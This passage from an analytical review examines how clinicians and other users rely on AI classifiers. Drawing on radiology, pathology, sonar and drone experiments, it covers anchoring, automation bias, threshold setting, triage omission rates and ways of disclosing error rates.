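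Without the countdown, experts gave a weight of 0.57 to their own first answer and 0.41 to the AI's estimate. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. For an expert who first answers 40% and sees an AI estimate of 60%, that difference moves the final answer by only about 1.4 percentage points. A separate measure of how far experts moved towards the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Time pressure therefore seems to make people rely on AI slightly more, whether or not it is right.

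The model may overstate anchoring because the experts made a new estimate for each image after two weeks. When a first estimate is off by chance, the second tends to be closer to the truth, and so closer to any accurate AI estimate, even if the expert ignores the AI.

The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts partly recognised bad advice, but regression to the mean also weakens this evidence. Sorting the images this way puts the first estimates that were furthest off by chance in the group with good advice, where a second look would have moved them towards the AI's estimate even without the advice.

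Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each image. Their experiment cannot show how working through a long queue of cases over a day affects people.

### Choosing what to do next

A reader can classify a lesion correctly and still let the AI influence what happens to the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 doctors training in radiology on 15 invented breast cases. The doctors read written reports and saw no images. Each report had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of the risk of cancer and one with a wrong estimate. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. For each case, the doctors saw one version, chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next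 step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

| | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: correct category | 57% | 39% |
| Early-stage residents: correct next step | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents: correct category | 88% | 85% |
| Advanced residents: correct next step | 91% | 89% |

When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right category, they followed the estimate 19.4% of the time when choosing the next step. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents think independently when classifying a lesion but delegate responsibility for deciding what to do about it.

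Another, less troubling explanation is that a category summarises the findings, whereas the decision to biopsy depends on the probability of cancer and the harm of missing it. A resident who believes the AI's high estimate could reasonably order a biopsy of a lesion that looks harmless.

The study is weak evidence that the next step is more vulnerable than the category. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the reverse combination, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of responses, but this is impossible given their totals. When the estimate was wrong, residents chose the right next step 101 times out of 150 and the right category 93 times, so at least eight responses (5.3%) must have had this combination. If the figure of 19.4% is correct, 26 did. The remaining evidence is that accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points for the next step and 10.7 for the category,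 and both figures are too uncertain to show that one fall was larger.

False alarms on real images can also change what readers recommend. Where the aneurysm product raised false alarms, the trainees recommended a follow-up MRI nine times without the product and 21 times with it. But the false alarms had made them more suspicious of an aneurysm, so their recommendations may only reflect their changed diagnoses.

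In the breast simulation, wrong AI estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. This supports the view that experience with the task helps. However, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody answered without an AI estimate, so some of the early-stage residents' errors may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than the AI's influence.

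### Confidence

The pathology experts who were more confident in their first estimate moved slightly less towards the AI. Each step up a five-point confidence scale reduced the movement by 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Experience had a somewhat larger effect. Each step up through four bands, from under five years to over 15, reduced the movement by 0.06.

Experts who were more confident in their *final* answer had moved further towards the AI, by 0.08 for each step in confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to align with it. Adopting the AI's estimate could also make people more confident, because their answer now agrees with it.

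AI can raise confidence without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 112 mammography examinations alone and then reassessed them with AI. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, when these residents changed only their confidence, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83% of the time. Nobody reassessed the images without AI, so some of the changes may have come from seeing the images a second time.

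Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the Barrett's experiment, the endoscopists' average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 9 when they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The second increase is based on 31 decisions and could be due to chance. Confidence was low before both kinds of change, which suggests that people mostly switch when they are unsure, and that they are then open to both good and bad advice.

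### Over-trust and under-trust in the same readers

Readers also reject outputs that are right. Roser and colleagues found that endoscopists gave a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in 16% of all decisions, while wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer in 1.9%. In the larynx experiment, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues counted 15 readings in which pathologists called a cancer a high-grade precancer even though the AI had identified it correctly, three times the number in which they switched from a correct cancer diagnosis to a wrong one. This imbalance is partly because the AI was usually right, so readers had more chances to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

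Agarwal and colleagues suggest that one habit can cause both errors. They analysed the same experiment as Yu and colleagues, with additional participants, bringing the total to 227 radiologists. The AI displayed a probability for each finding and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely cause.

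The researchers described the radiologists' reasoning with two weights:

log odds after the output = b × log (likelihood ratio of the output) + d × log odds from own reading

The ideal user described earlier would set both weights to 1 and allow for any overlap in the evidence. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", which they define as the opposite of automation bias. But the best-fitting version of the model also included signal dependence neglect, so these radiologists both underweighted the AI and double-counted evidence.

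Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and sees an AI output that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 60%. With the estimated weights, and leaving aside a constant in the model, she raises it only to about 32%, so she trusts the AI too little.

Now suppose the AI's output is based on a shadow that she has already taken into account. The output then adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 20%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she again raises her estimate to 32%, but this time she has trusted the AI too much.

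The radiologists' results fit this account. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but fell when its prediction was uncertain. At AI probabilities between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates when an ideal user would have lowered them. AI also appeared to reduce accuracy when radiologists had been confident that disease was absent. That result is less certain because the researchers sorted the images by the radiologists' unaided answers, so regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

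A general warning to trust the AI less would reduce the harm when it repeats what radiologists have already seen, but it would also lead them to underuse the AI's independent evidence even more. Encouraging them to trust it more would have the opposite effect. To avoid both errors, radiologists would need to know when the AI has detected something they missed.

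## Setting the threshold for the person and the classifier together

People who use a classifier correct some of its errors and adopt others, so the threshold that suits the classifier alone may not suit the classifier and person together. In the Taib experiment, readers missed cancers that the software had missed but dismissed many of its false alarms. This seems to favour a low threshold, where the software flags anything suspicious and the reader decides which flags are real, but older mammography software worked much like this and produced poor results.

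### Older mammography software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for mammography in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

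*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested detection software on 120 mammography examinations. Of these, 31 were earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found between screening rounds, and the rest were healthy. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each examination. It marked 82% of the healthy examinations, but it marked the right place in only about half of the 31 earlier mammograms.

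Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without the marks. With the marks, they identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. These rates give a d′ of 0.49 without the marks and 0.51 with them. The radiologists were more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling which ones had cancer. The totals also imply that they passed over at least one in eight of the correctly marked cancers, even if every cancer they identified had a correct mark.

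*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. Nearly all of those marks must have been wrong, but it is hard to reject so many without also rejecting the few correct ones. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

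Two large US studies found no overall benefit from the software. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes the first, in which Fenton and colleagues studied mammograms from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used it. At seven facilities that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but radiologists still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations.

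Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read with or without computer-aided detection software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues did not assign the mammograms at random, and half of these radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their examinations, so the comparison uses a small and possibly unusual set of unaided readings. They urge caution about this comparison.

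The almost unchanged specificity suggests that radiologists had learned to dismiss the false marks. If they dismissed the true ones too but still took an unmarked image as reassuring, the software's misses would have misled them without its correct marks helping them. But because this software combined many false marks with poor detection of subtle cancers, its failure is only weak evidence against a low threshold on a better classifier.

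### A task with cheap false alarms

A low threshold worked well for people who blur faces in videos. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) tested 78 professional annotators who had to draw a box around every face in 30-second clips. Sensitivity matters most in this task because a face left visible in one frame can reveal who someone is.

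One third of the annotators worked without AI. Another third corrected the boxes of a high-precision AI, which kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8 and therefore had a high PPV. The rest corrected the boxes of a high-sensitivity AI, which started from every detection with a confidence of at least 0.01. The table combines sensitivity and PPV in the F1 score, which is 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV).

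| | No AI | High-precision AI | High-sensitivity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the finished work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

The high-sensitivity AI saved more time than the high-precision AI, even though its F1 score was lower. Its users also found a larger share of the faces. On the easiest videos, with about one face in view, neither AI saved a detectable amount of time.

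Annotators could delete a false face from the whole video with two clicks. To add a missing face, they had to draw a box and adjust it as the face moved through up to 900 frames. The high-sensitivity AI left them more false faces to delete and fewer missing faces to add.

Xu and colleagues then removed the AI and gave everyone 12 new videos. Annotators who had used the high-sensitivity AI were as fast as those who had never used AI. Those who had used the high-precision AI were slower than both groups, mainly because the less experienced among them had slowed down. They also found a smaller share of the faces than former users of the high-sensitivity AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that after two or three weeks with an AI that missed faces, these annotators had come to accept its standard as good enough. But they do not report a significant difference in sensitivity between these annotators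 and those who had never used AI, so the evidence that the high-precision AI lastingly reduced sensitivity is weaker than the evidence that it slowed people down.

The two AIs differed in more than their thresholds. In pilot sessions, a small number of errors, such as clusters of overlapping boxes and faces that flickered in and out, took up most of the annotators' time. Xu and colleagues therefore designed the high-sensitivity AI to remove overlapping boxes and any face that appeared for fewer than ten frames in a row. The high-precision AI used standard tracking software built to run without a person. The experiment supports combining a low threshold with work to make false alarms easy to dismiss, but it did not test the low threshold alone.

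Faces are also easy to recognise. An annotator can usually tell at once that a false box contains no face, whereas a radiologist can study a harmless mass and remain unsure.

### Matching the errors to the user

If users can catch one kind of error more easily than the other, it makes sense to choose a threshold that produces more of that kind. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with 58 volunteers from a citizen-science project on Alzheimer's disease. They watched short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Half the videos showed a stall.

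Each volunteer judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI, and then judged another 40 with its advice. The AI was right 75% of the time in every group, but its sensitivity and specificity varied. Both were 75% in the balanced version. Another version had 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity, and the third had the reverse.

| | Users' sensitivity, alone and with AI | Users' specificity, alone and with AI | Users' accuracy, alone and with AI |
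|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced AI | 57%, 66% | 75%, 79% | 66%, 72% |
| High-specificity AI | 56%, 60% | 75%, 84% | 66%, 72% |
| High-sensitivity AI | 59%, 72% | 77%, 81% | 68%, 77% |

The volunteers were weaker at spotting stalls than at recognising flow, and the high-sensitivity AI was strongest at spotting stalls. Their accuracy rose most with this version, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

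Inkpen and colleagues found a clearer pattern among the 33 volunteers of intermediate skill. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the high-sensitivity AI, from 68% to 72% with the high-specificity AI and from 66% to 70% with the balanced one. But only eight of them used the high-sensitivity AI. The researchers also tested the improvement with each version of the AI separately, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the gains differed. The least skilled volunteers improved with every version, while the most skilled did not improve with any.

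Volunteers agreed with about 32% of the wrong outputs from the high-sensitivity AI and 52% of those from the high-specificity AI. They would have made many of the same errors without AI, since on their own they misjudged 23% to 25% of the flowing vessels and 41% to 44% of the stalled ones. Most of the difference arose because the false alarms occurred on videos of flowing vessels, which the volunteers already judged well. It is therefore weak evidence that people resist false alarms better than misses.

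A threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. A radiologist who misses few cancers but recalls many healthy women mainly needs help with specificity, so a high-sensitivity classifier may add little.

Users are unlikely to work out the error profile for themselves. The volunteers practised on 40 videos and saw the correct answer each time. Yet of the 33 who had a lopsided AI and answered the question, only nine could say which kind of vessel it got wrong more often. Most thought its errors were evenly divided.

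Makers often set a separate threshold for each disease that a classifier detects, which assumes that users will judge each kind of output on its own record. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) found in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* that people may not. They asked 611 online participants to forecast how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. For each forecast, they could use their own answer or delegate to an AI.

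Participants delegated the easy crop to the AI less often when it made large errors on the hard crop, even though its forecasts for the easy crop were as good as possible in the conditions compared. Delegation fell from 46% to 35% in one version of the experiment and from 52% to 41% in another.

Errors on the easy crop, by contrast, raised the share of hard forecasts that participants delegated from 71% to 82% in one version and made no detectable difference in the other. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the increase. Perhaps the AI's failures on the easy crop made its skill at the hard one more noticeable.

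Participants had seen only 30 examples of the AI's work before they had to choose, so some may reasonably have treated its errors on one crop as a sign of its general quality. The experiment also tested laypeople working with numbers, not clinicians reading images. But it raises the possibility that users of a chest X-ray classifier with many false alarms for one disease would come to ignore its alarms for another.

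### When the AI reads first

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested what happens when AI replaces the first radiologist. They used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists served as second readers and saw boxes drawn by either a commercial AI or another radiologist. They could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly chose whether the AI or a radiologist read each case first, and whether the second reader knew which.

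They set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity would match the average radiologist's. At that threshold, its specificity was 13 percentage points lower.

| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's specificity | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |
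| Estimated recalls per 1,000 women screened | 168 | 208 |

The second readers corrected wrong first opinions more readily when those opinions came from the AI. In a model that adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI first. Most of this effect came from second readers dismissing false alarms, but they didn't dismiss enough to offset the larger number the AI had raised, so final specificity was still lower with the AI first.

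Sossavi and colleagues interpret the doubled odds as a sign that readers examine an AI's opinion more critically, but the AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. A radiologist's false alarm marks tissue that one trained person has already misjudged, whereas some of the AI's boxes surrounded harmless calcium deposits that few radiologists would mistake for cancer. The random disclosure is better evidence. Second readers corrected the AI in 19.1% of cases when they knew it was an AI and in 13.6% when they did not, which suggests that knowing made them more critical, though only somewhat.

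The paper attributes the lower final accuracy to the AI's poor specificity, but final sensitivity was also 5.5 percentage points lower. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists had found almost the same share of cancers, so the AI's misses cannot explain much of this gap. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a box that the AI had correctly placed on a cancer, while no second reader dismissed a radiologist's correct box. These dismissals make up about half of the cancers missed with the AI first, enough to account for the whole gap in sensitivity. Readers who are quick to reject an AI's false alarms may also reject its correct ones, as in the cry wolf effect.

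The experiment tested only one threshold. A higher one would have spared the second readers many false alarms and perhaps made them take the remaining boxes more seriously, but the AI would also have missed more cancers. More than a third of the women had cancer, so the balance between false alarms and missed cancers could differ in ordinary screening. The readers also lacked earlier mammograms, which would probably have helped them dismiss false alarms.

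### When more alarms are worth having

An additional alarm on a cancer helps only if the reader would otherwise have missed the cancer and accepts the alarm. The gain from a lower threshold is therefore

extra cancers caught = extra cancers flagged × share the reader would have missed × share of those alarms the reader accepts

At UCLA, the lower threshold flagged about 12 more cancers per 10,000 women, with about 2,750 more false alarms. Radiologists there found 88.6% of cancers without AI. If they would have missed 11.4% of these 12 cancers, the lower threshold would catch at most 1.4 more. That is about 2,000 false alarms for each extra cancer caught, close to the estimate for the older software. This ratio could be lower, because cancers with low scores are probably subtle ones that radiologists miss more often than average. It could also be higher, because radiologists reject some true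 alarms.

At ten seconds each, checking 2,000 alarms would take between five and six hours. Many programmes might accept that to find one more cancer. But if the reader wrongly recalled one woman for every 50 false alarms, finding that cancer would also involve 40 needless recalls. How easily the reader can tell a false alarm from a true one can therefore matter more than how long each check takes.

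How easily people dismiss false alarms depends on the type of finding. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those on small ones and only 21% of those on harmless masses. Raising the threshold for masses alone would reduce these false alarms, but it would also remove true alarms where they are most needed, because 68 of the 95 cancers in the set were masses. For such findings, a better approach may be a further test that can confirm or rule out cancer, provided that it is cheap and safe enough to use on many healthy people.

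High sensitivity is most useful when a second look is quick and conclusive, a miss has serious consequences, and the classifier finds things that its users overlook. Face annotation meets all three conditions. A low threshold is likely to work poorly when false alarms resemble disease, when users already find most of what the classifier adds, or when alarms are so frequent that users begin to dismiss the true ones. Before installing the software, a clinic could check for the first two problems by running it on old cases and comparing its alarms with the original readings. The third depends on how users respond to alarms, so only a trial with users can test for it.

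### Examinations that nobody reads

In rule-out triage, the classifier removes the examinations with the lowest scores and no radiologist reads them. This means no radiologist can catch the cancers it misses in those examinations, or be misled by the absence of a flag. The threshold here is the score below which the classifier removes an examination, so a lower threshold means fewer removals and fewer missed cancers.

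The obvious measure of harm is the false omission rate, the share of removed examinations that show cancer. But radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, therefore distinguish two rates. (Bernstein also led the chest X-ray experiment with the invented classifier.)

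gross false omission rate = cancers removed ÷ examinations removed

net false omission rate = cancers removed that radiologists would have caught ÷ examinations removed

An AI model called Mirai scored 114,229 old mammograms, which included 864 cancers diagnosed within a year. Radiologists had caught 716 of these without AI and missed 148. The table shows what would have happened at two thresholds on Mirai's scale from 0 to 1.

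| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations removed | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers removed | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Needless recalls avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

The rates look tiny because nearly all the removed examinations are healthy. At the higher threshold, a net rate of 0.17% means losing 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had caught, or about one in five. At the lower threshold, the loss is about one in 24. A hospital that looked only at the false omission rate could easily underestimate the harm.

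The higher threshold comes from Youden's J, a common rule that picks the score at which sensitivity plus specificity is greatest. The rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. With 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer, using it means treating one missed cancer as no worse than having a radiologist read 131 healthy examinations. Those readings would take less than an hour at 25 seconds each and lead to about nine needless recalls, at the rate for the removed examinations. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that would want a lower threshold.

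Triage might also help radiologists find more cancers among the examinations that remain. They would have fewer to read, and cancer would be more common among them: 1.1% at the lower threshold and 2.2% at the higher one, compared with 0.76% before. Bernstein and colleagues therefore calculate a third rate:

adjusted net rate = (caught cancers lost − extra cancers found among the rest) ÷ examinations removed

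At the lower threshold, the remaining examinations include 129 cancers that radiologists had previously missed. If radiologists found 30% of these, a figure chosen for illustration, they would find about 39 more cancers but lose 30. At the higher threshold, the remaining examinations include only 66 such cancers, so radiologists would find about 20 more but lose 141.

The 30% is an assumption, but the counts show how much improvement each threshold would require. At 0.05, radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they had missed (30 of 129) to break even. At 0.20, finding every one would not be enough. Even 23% may be too much to expect, because some of these cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. Radiologists who know that the AI has kept an examination may also recall more healthy women, which would offset some of the reduction in needless recalls.

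## Telling users how often each output is wrong

Whatever threshold a clinic chooses, its readers are unlikely to discover the resulting pattern of errors on their own, as the blood-vessel experiment showed. Misses are especially easy to overlook. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students watch for an event in a hidden window with the help of an alarm. Students whose alarm missed a third of the events checked the window unprompted no more often than those whose alarm missed less than a tenth.

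The obvious remedy is to tell users the error rates, but there are several ways to state them, and some are easy to misunderstand.

### Which figure to disclose

A reader wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease if there is an alarm, and how likely the patient is to be healthy if there isn't. Only the PPV and NPV give these probabilities directly. The table gives the figures for the mammography software at the lower UCLA threshold, again assuming 60 cancers in 10,000 women.

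| Figure | Value | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 59% | How often the software is right across all examinations |
| Sensitivity | 94% | How often it flags women who have cancer |
| Specificity | 59% | How often it leaves healthy women unflagged |
| PPV | 1.4% | How often a flagged woman has cancer |
| NPV | 99.94% | How often an unflagged woman is healthy |

Overall accuracy averages the cases where the program raises an alarm with those where it doesn't. Here it far overstates how often an alarm is right and far understates how often the absence of one is right. The AUC is even less helpful because it does not depend on the threshold. It would be the same at both UCLA thresholds, although the lower one produces three times as many false alarms. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were told only that the program's AUC was above 0.85, so they could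 not tell whether to expect misses or false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a classifier is right given whether the patient has the disease, which the person using it does not know. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, note that people, including physicians, often give the sensitivity when asked for the PPV. In their mammography example, the sensitivity is 80% but the PPV is only about 7%.

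*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses a test with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. The test is positive in 84% of people without the disease, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by less than 1.2. A doctor who knew only the sensitivity might still take a positive result very seriously.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) argues that sensitivity and specificity usually belong in descriptions of a test, and that predictive values are more informative in actual screening. However, a maker cannot give one positive predictive value that holds everywhere, because it depends on prevalence. Each clinic has to calculate its own value from the maker's sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence, or count its own results. Counting takes time, since some cancers are found only a year or more after the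 examination. The clinic also has to do this again when the software, the threshold or the mix of patients changes.

### A display in natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single group, which keep the rarity of the disease in view. A clinic with the UCLA figures could show its readers this:

| Of every 10,000 women screened here | Have cancer | Do not have cancer |
|---|---|---|
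| 4,171 flagged by the software | 56 | 4,115 |
| 5,829 not flagged | 4 | 5,825 |
| All 10,000 | 60 | 9,940 |

*Cancers diagnosed within one year of screening.*

The reader finds the row that matches the output on the screen and needs no formula. An NPV of 99.94% is high largely because 99.4% of women are healthy to begin with. Comparing the matching row with the bottom row shows the reader how much the absence of a flag changes the probability that a woman is healthy.

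A classifier with several classes needs a table with a row for each label. For the invented pathology classifier, the precancer row would include the 20 cancers mislabeled as precancer, which a general warning about over-calling leaves out.

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggests why users need to know how often the AI is wrong for each diagnosis it gives. Forty-six people judged online whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. With the second version, participants were worse at following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. People's tendency to neglect a disease's rarity and the AI's bias towards dengue also reinforced each other.

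Separate counts may also be necessary for some groups of patients. At Johns Hopkins, for example, alarms were right much less often for women with earlier breast surgery or a biopsy marker.

### Does the choice of figure change behaviour?

Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three kinds of disclosure in *Not all information is equal*. Sixty students steered simulated drones with a joystick while watching for a person in the drones' photos. They could see only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it found a person, and students could accept its result or switch screens to check the photos.

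Each student used a weak detector, which was right on 74% of trials, and a strong one, which was right on 90%. A person appeared on 30% of trials, but the students did not know this. One group learned the detectors' overall accuracy, another their PPV and NPV, and another their sensitivity and specificity. The researchers explained the figures, had every student calculate an example and kept the figures on the screen. These are the results with the weak detector:

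| | Told overall accuracy | Told PPV and NPV | Told sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures disclosed | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Alarms accepted without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Silences accepted without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Correct decisions about the photos | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Steering score (out of 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Which accuracy figure students were given strongly affected how much they relied on the detector. Those who knew its sensitivity and specificity checked most silences, although 92% of silences were correct, and they steered worse. With the strong detector, the three groups accepted 80%, 91% and 60% of silences without checking. The differences in how students treated alarms and in how accurately they judged the photos could be due to chance.

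Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as targets, so a user whose detector has an NPV of 92% should accept 92% of its silences. But students could not tell which silences were wrong, so they had no sensible way to choose the other 8%. Finding a missed person earned at most five points, so checking a silence gained less than 0.4 points on average. If looking at the photos lost a student more steering points than that, the best policy was never to check a silence, and if it lost fewer, always to check. Students who checked more had lower steering scores, which suggests that checking lost more points than it gained. Disclosing the predictive values therefore probably moved students in the right direction, but the best target was probably to accept every silence rather than the percentage given by the NPV.

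Schuler (2024) reanalysed these data in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. By the second half of the trials with the weak detector, 14 of the 20 students who knew its predictive values consistently accepted silence, and 11 consistently checked alarms. In the other two groups, only two and five students consistently accepted silence. Knowing these values seems to have helped students respond to alarms and silence separately, as they should under Meyer's theory.

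Schuler then tested whether natural frequencies work better than percentages. Seventy-eight students did the same drone task with a detector that had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. Twenty-six saw these values as percentages and 26 saw them as frequencies. The other 26, whose data came from an earlier experiment, saw no figures. Total scores did not differ detectably between the groups. In the last quarter of the trials, ten students who saw frequencies consistently accepted the detector's silence without checking, compared with five who saw percentages and four who saw no figures.

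The evidence for that effect is weak, though the effect would be worrying because a threat was present in one in four cases without an alert. Schuler's statistical test combined the counts from all four quarters, so it included each student four times. The differences between the groups in the last quarter's counts and in average rates of reliance could easily be due to chance.

Every student in both experiments learned after each trial whether the decision had been correct. This may be why the error rates made so little difference in Schuler's experiment, since students who weren't shown them could learn from experience, and students who were shown them only adjusted somewhat faster. Radiologists rarely get this feedback, so they have more to gain from being told the error rates.

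They may also have more to lose. In the drone task, participants who accepted the aid's silence saved effort for steering, and they lost five points for each person they missed. In the Taib experiment, the absence of a mark led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. A high NPV on the screen could make such misses more likely, especially if nothing beside it shows how rare the disease is.

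### The mine-detection experiment

Navies use sonar to search the seabed for mines, and software outlines suspicious objects in the images for an operator to judge. Because a missed mine can sink a ship, the software usually has a low threshold for flagging objects, so it raises many false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether operators do better when they know about this tendency.

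Seventy students looked at sonar images, half of which contained an artificial mine. They clicked on the spot where they saw a mine or on a box marked "NO MINE". After a training block with feedback, they judged two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 images with a detector, all without feedback. The detector used a low setting in one block and a high setting in the other, and half of the students used the low setting first. It was right on 83% of images at both settings, but its errors were divided differently.

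| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 50 mine-free images | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Correct silences | 44 | 38 |
| PPV | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| NPV | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

The detector was 83% accurate at both settings, but its alarms were more often correct at the low setting than at the high one, and the reverse was true of its silence. A user who knew only the overall accuracy would have had no reason to treat the two settings differently.

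All the students heard that the detector was imperfect and that its false alarm rate could change, and they saw an example of each kind of correct output and error. A randomly chosen half also learned before each block whether that rate was high or low.

The informed students rated the detector as more trustworthy. Their response bias (the decision criterion c) was also steadier. Among uninformed students, c fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, which means they reported mines more readily when the detector did. Among informed students, it barely changed (1.12 and 1.09). But informed students were no better at telling mines from clutter.

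Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier bias as an improvement, because mines were equally common at both settings. They suggest that the uninformed students' shift may reflect automation bias. But the steadier bias may not be an improvement. Taken at face value, a c of around 1.1 and an average accuracy of about 82% imply that students found roughly two thirds of the mines and reported hardly any false ones. At the high setting, the detector had flagged 90% of the mines, so students must have rejected at least a quarter of its correct alarms. If a missed mine is at least as bad as a false report, students were too reluctant to report mines, and the uninformed students' shift was a small improvement.

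Neither group gained from the detector. Students were right on 84% of images in their second block without it, 81% with the low setting and 82% with the high one. If their errors had been unrelated to the detector's, an ideal user could have reached about 90%, though some of the mines were probably hard for both to detect, which would lower that figure. Still, the disclosure did not measurably help students combine the detector's evidence with their own. The students were also novices, and trained operators might recognise more of the detector's errors and so make better use of a warning about them.

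### How the script could mislead

According to the published script, the experimenter told informed students to expect a false alarm on 12% or 24% "of the trials". Those rates applied only to the mine-free images. Across all images, the rates were 6% and 12%.

A student who took the script literally would have expected 24 false alarms in the 100 images at the high setting, twice the true number. With 45 correct alarms, that implies a PPV of 65% instead of 79%, so the disclosure would have led the student to distrust alarms too much. A student who misheard it as 24% of *alarms* would have been nearly right, since 21% of alarms were false, but only because half of the images contained a mine. If one image in 100 contained a mine, the same detector would still raise false alarms on 24% of mine-free images, but 96% of its alarms would be false.

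The script also gave no figure for how often the detector missed mines. As printed, it stated that the detector might find fewer mines at the high setting, when it actually found more. If the experimenters read this aloud, they misinformed students at both settings about how far they could rely on the detector when it flagged nothing.

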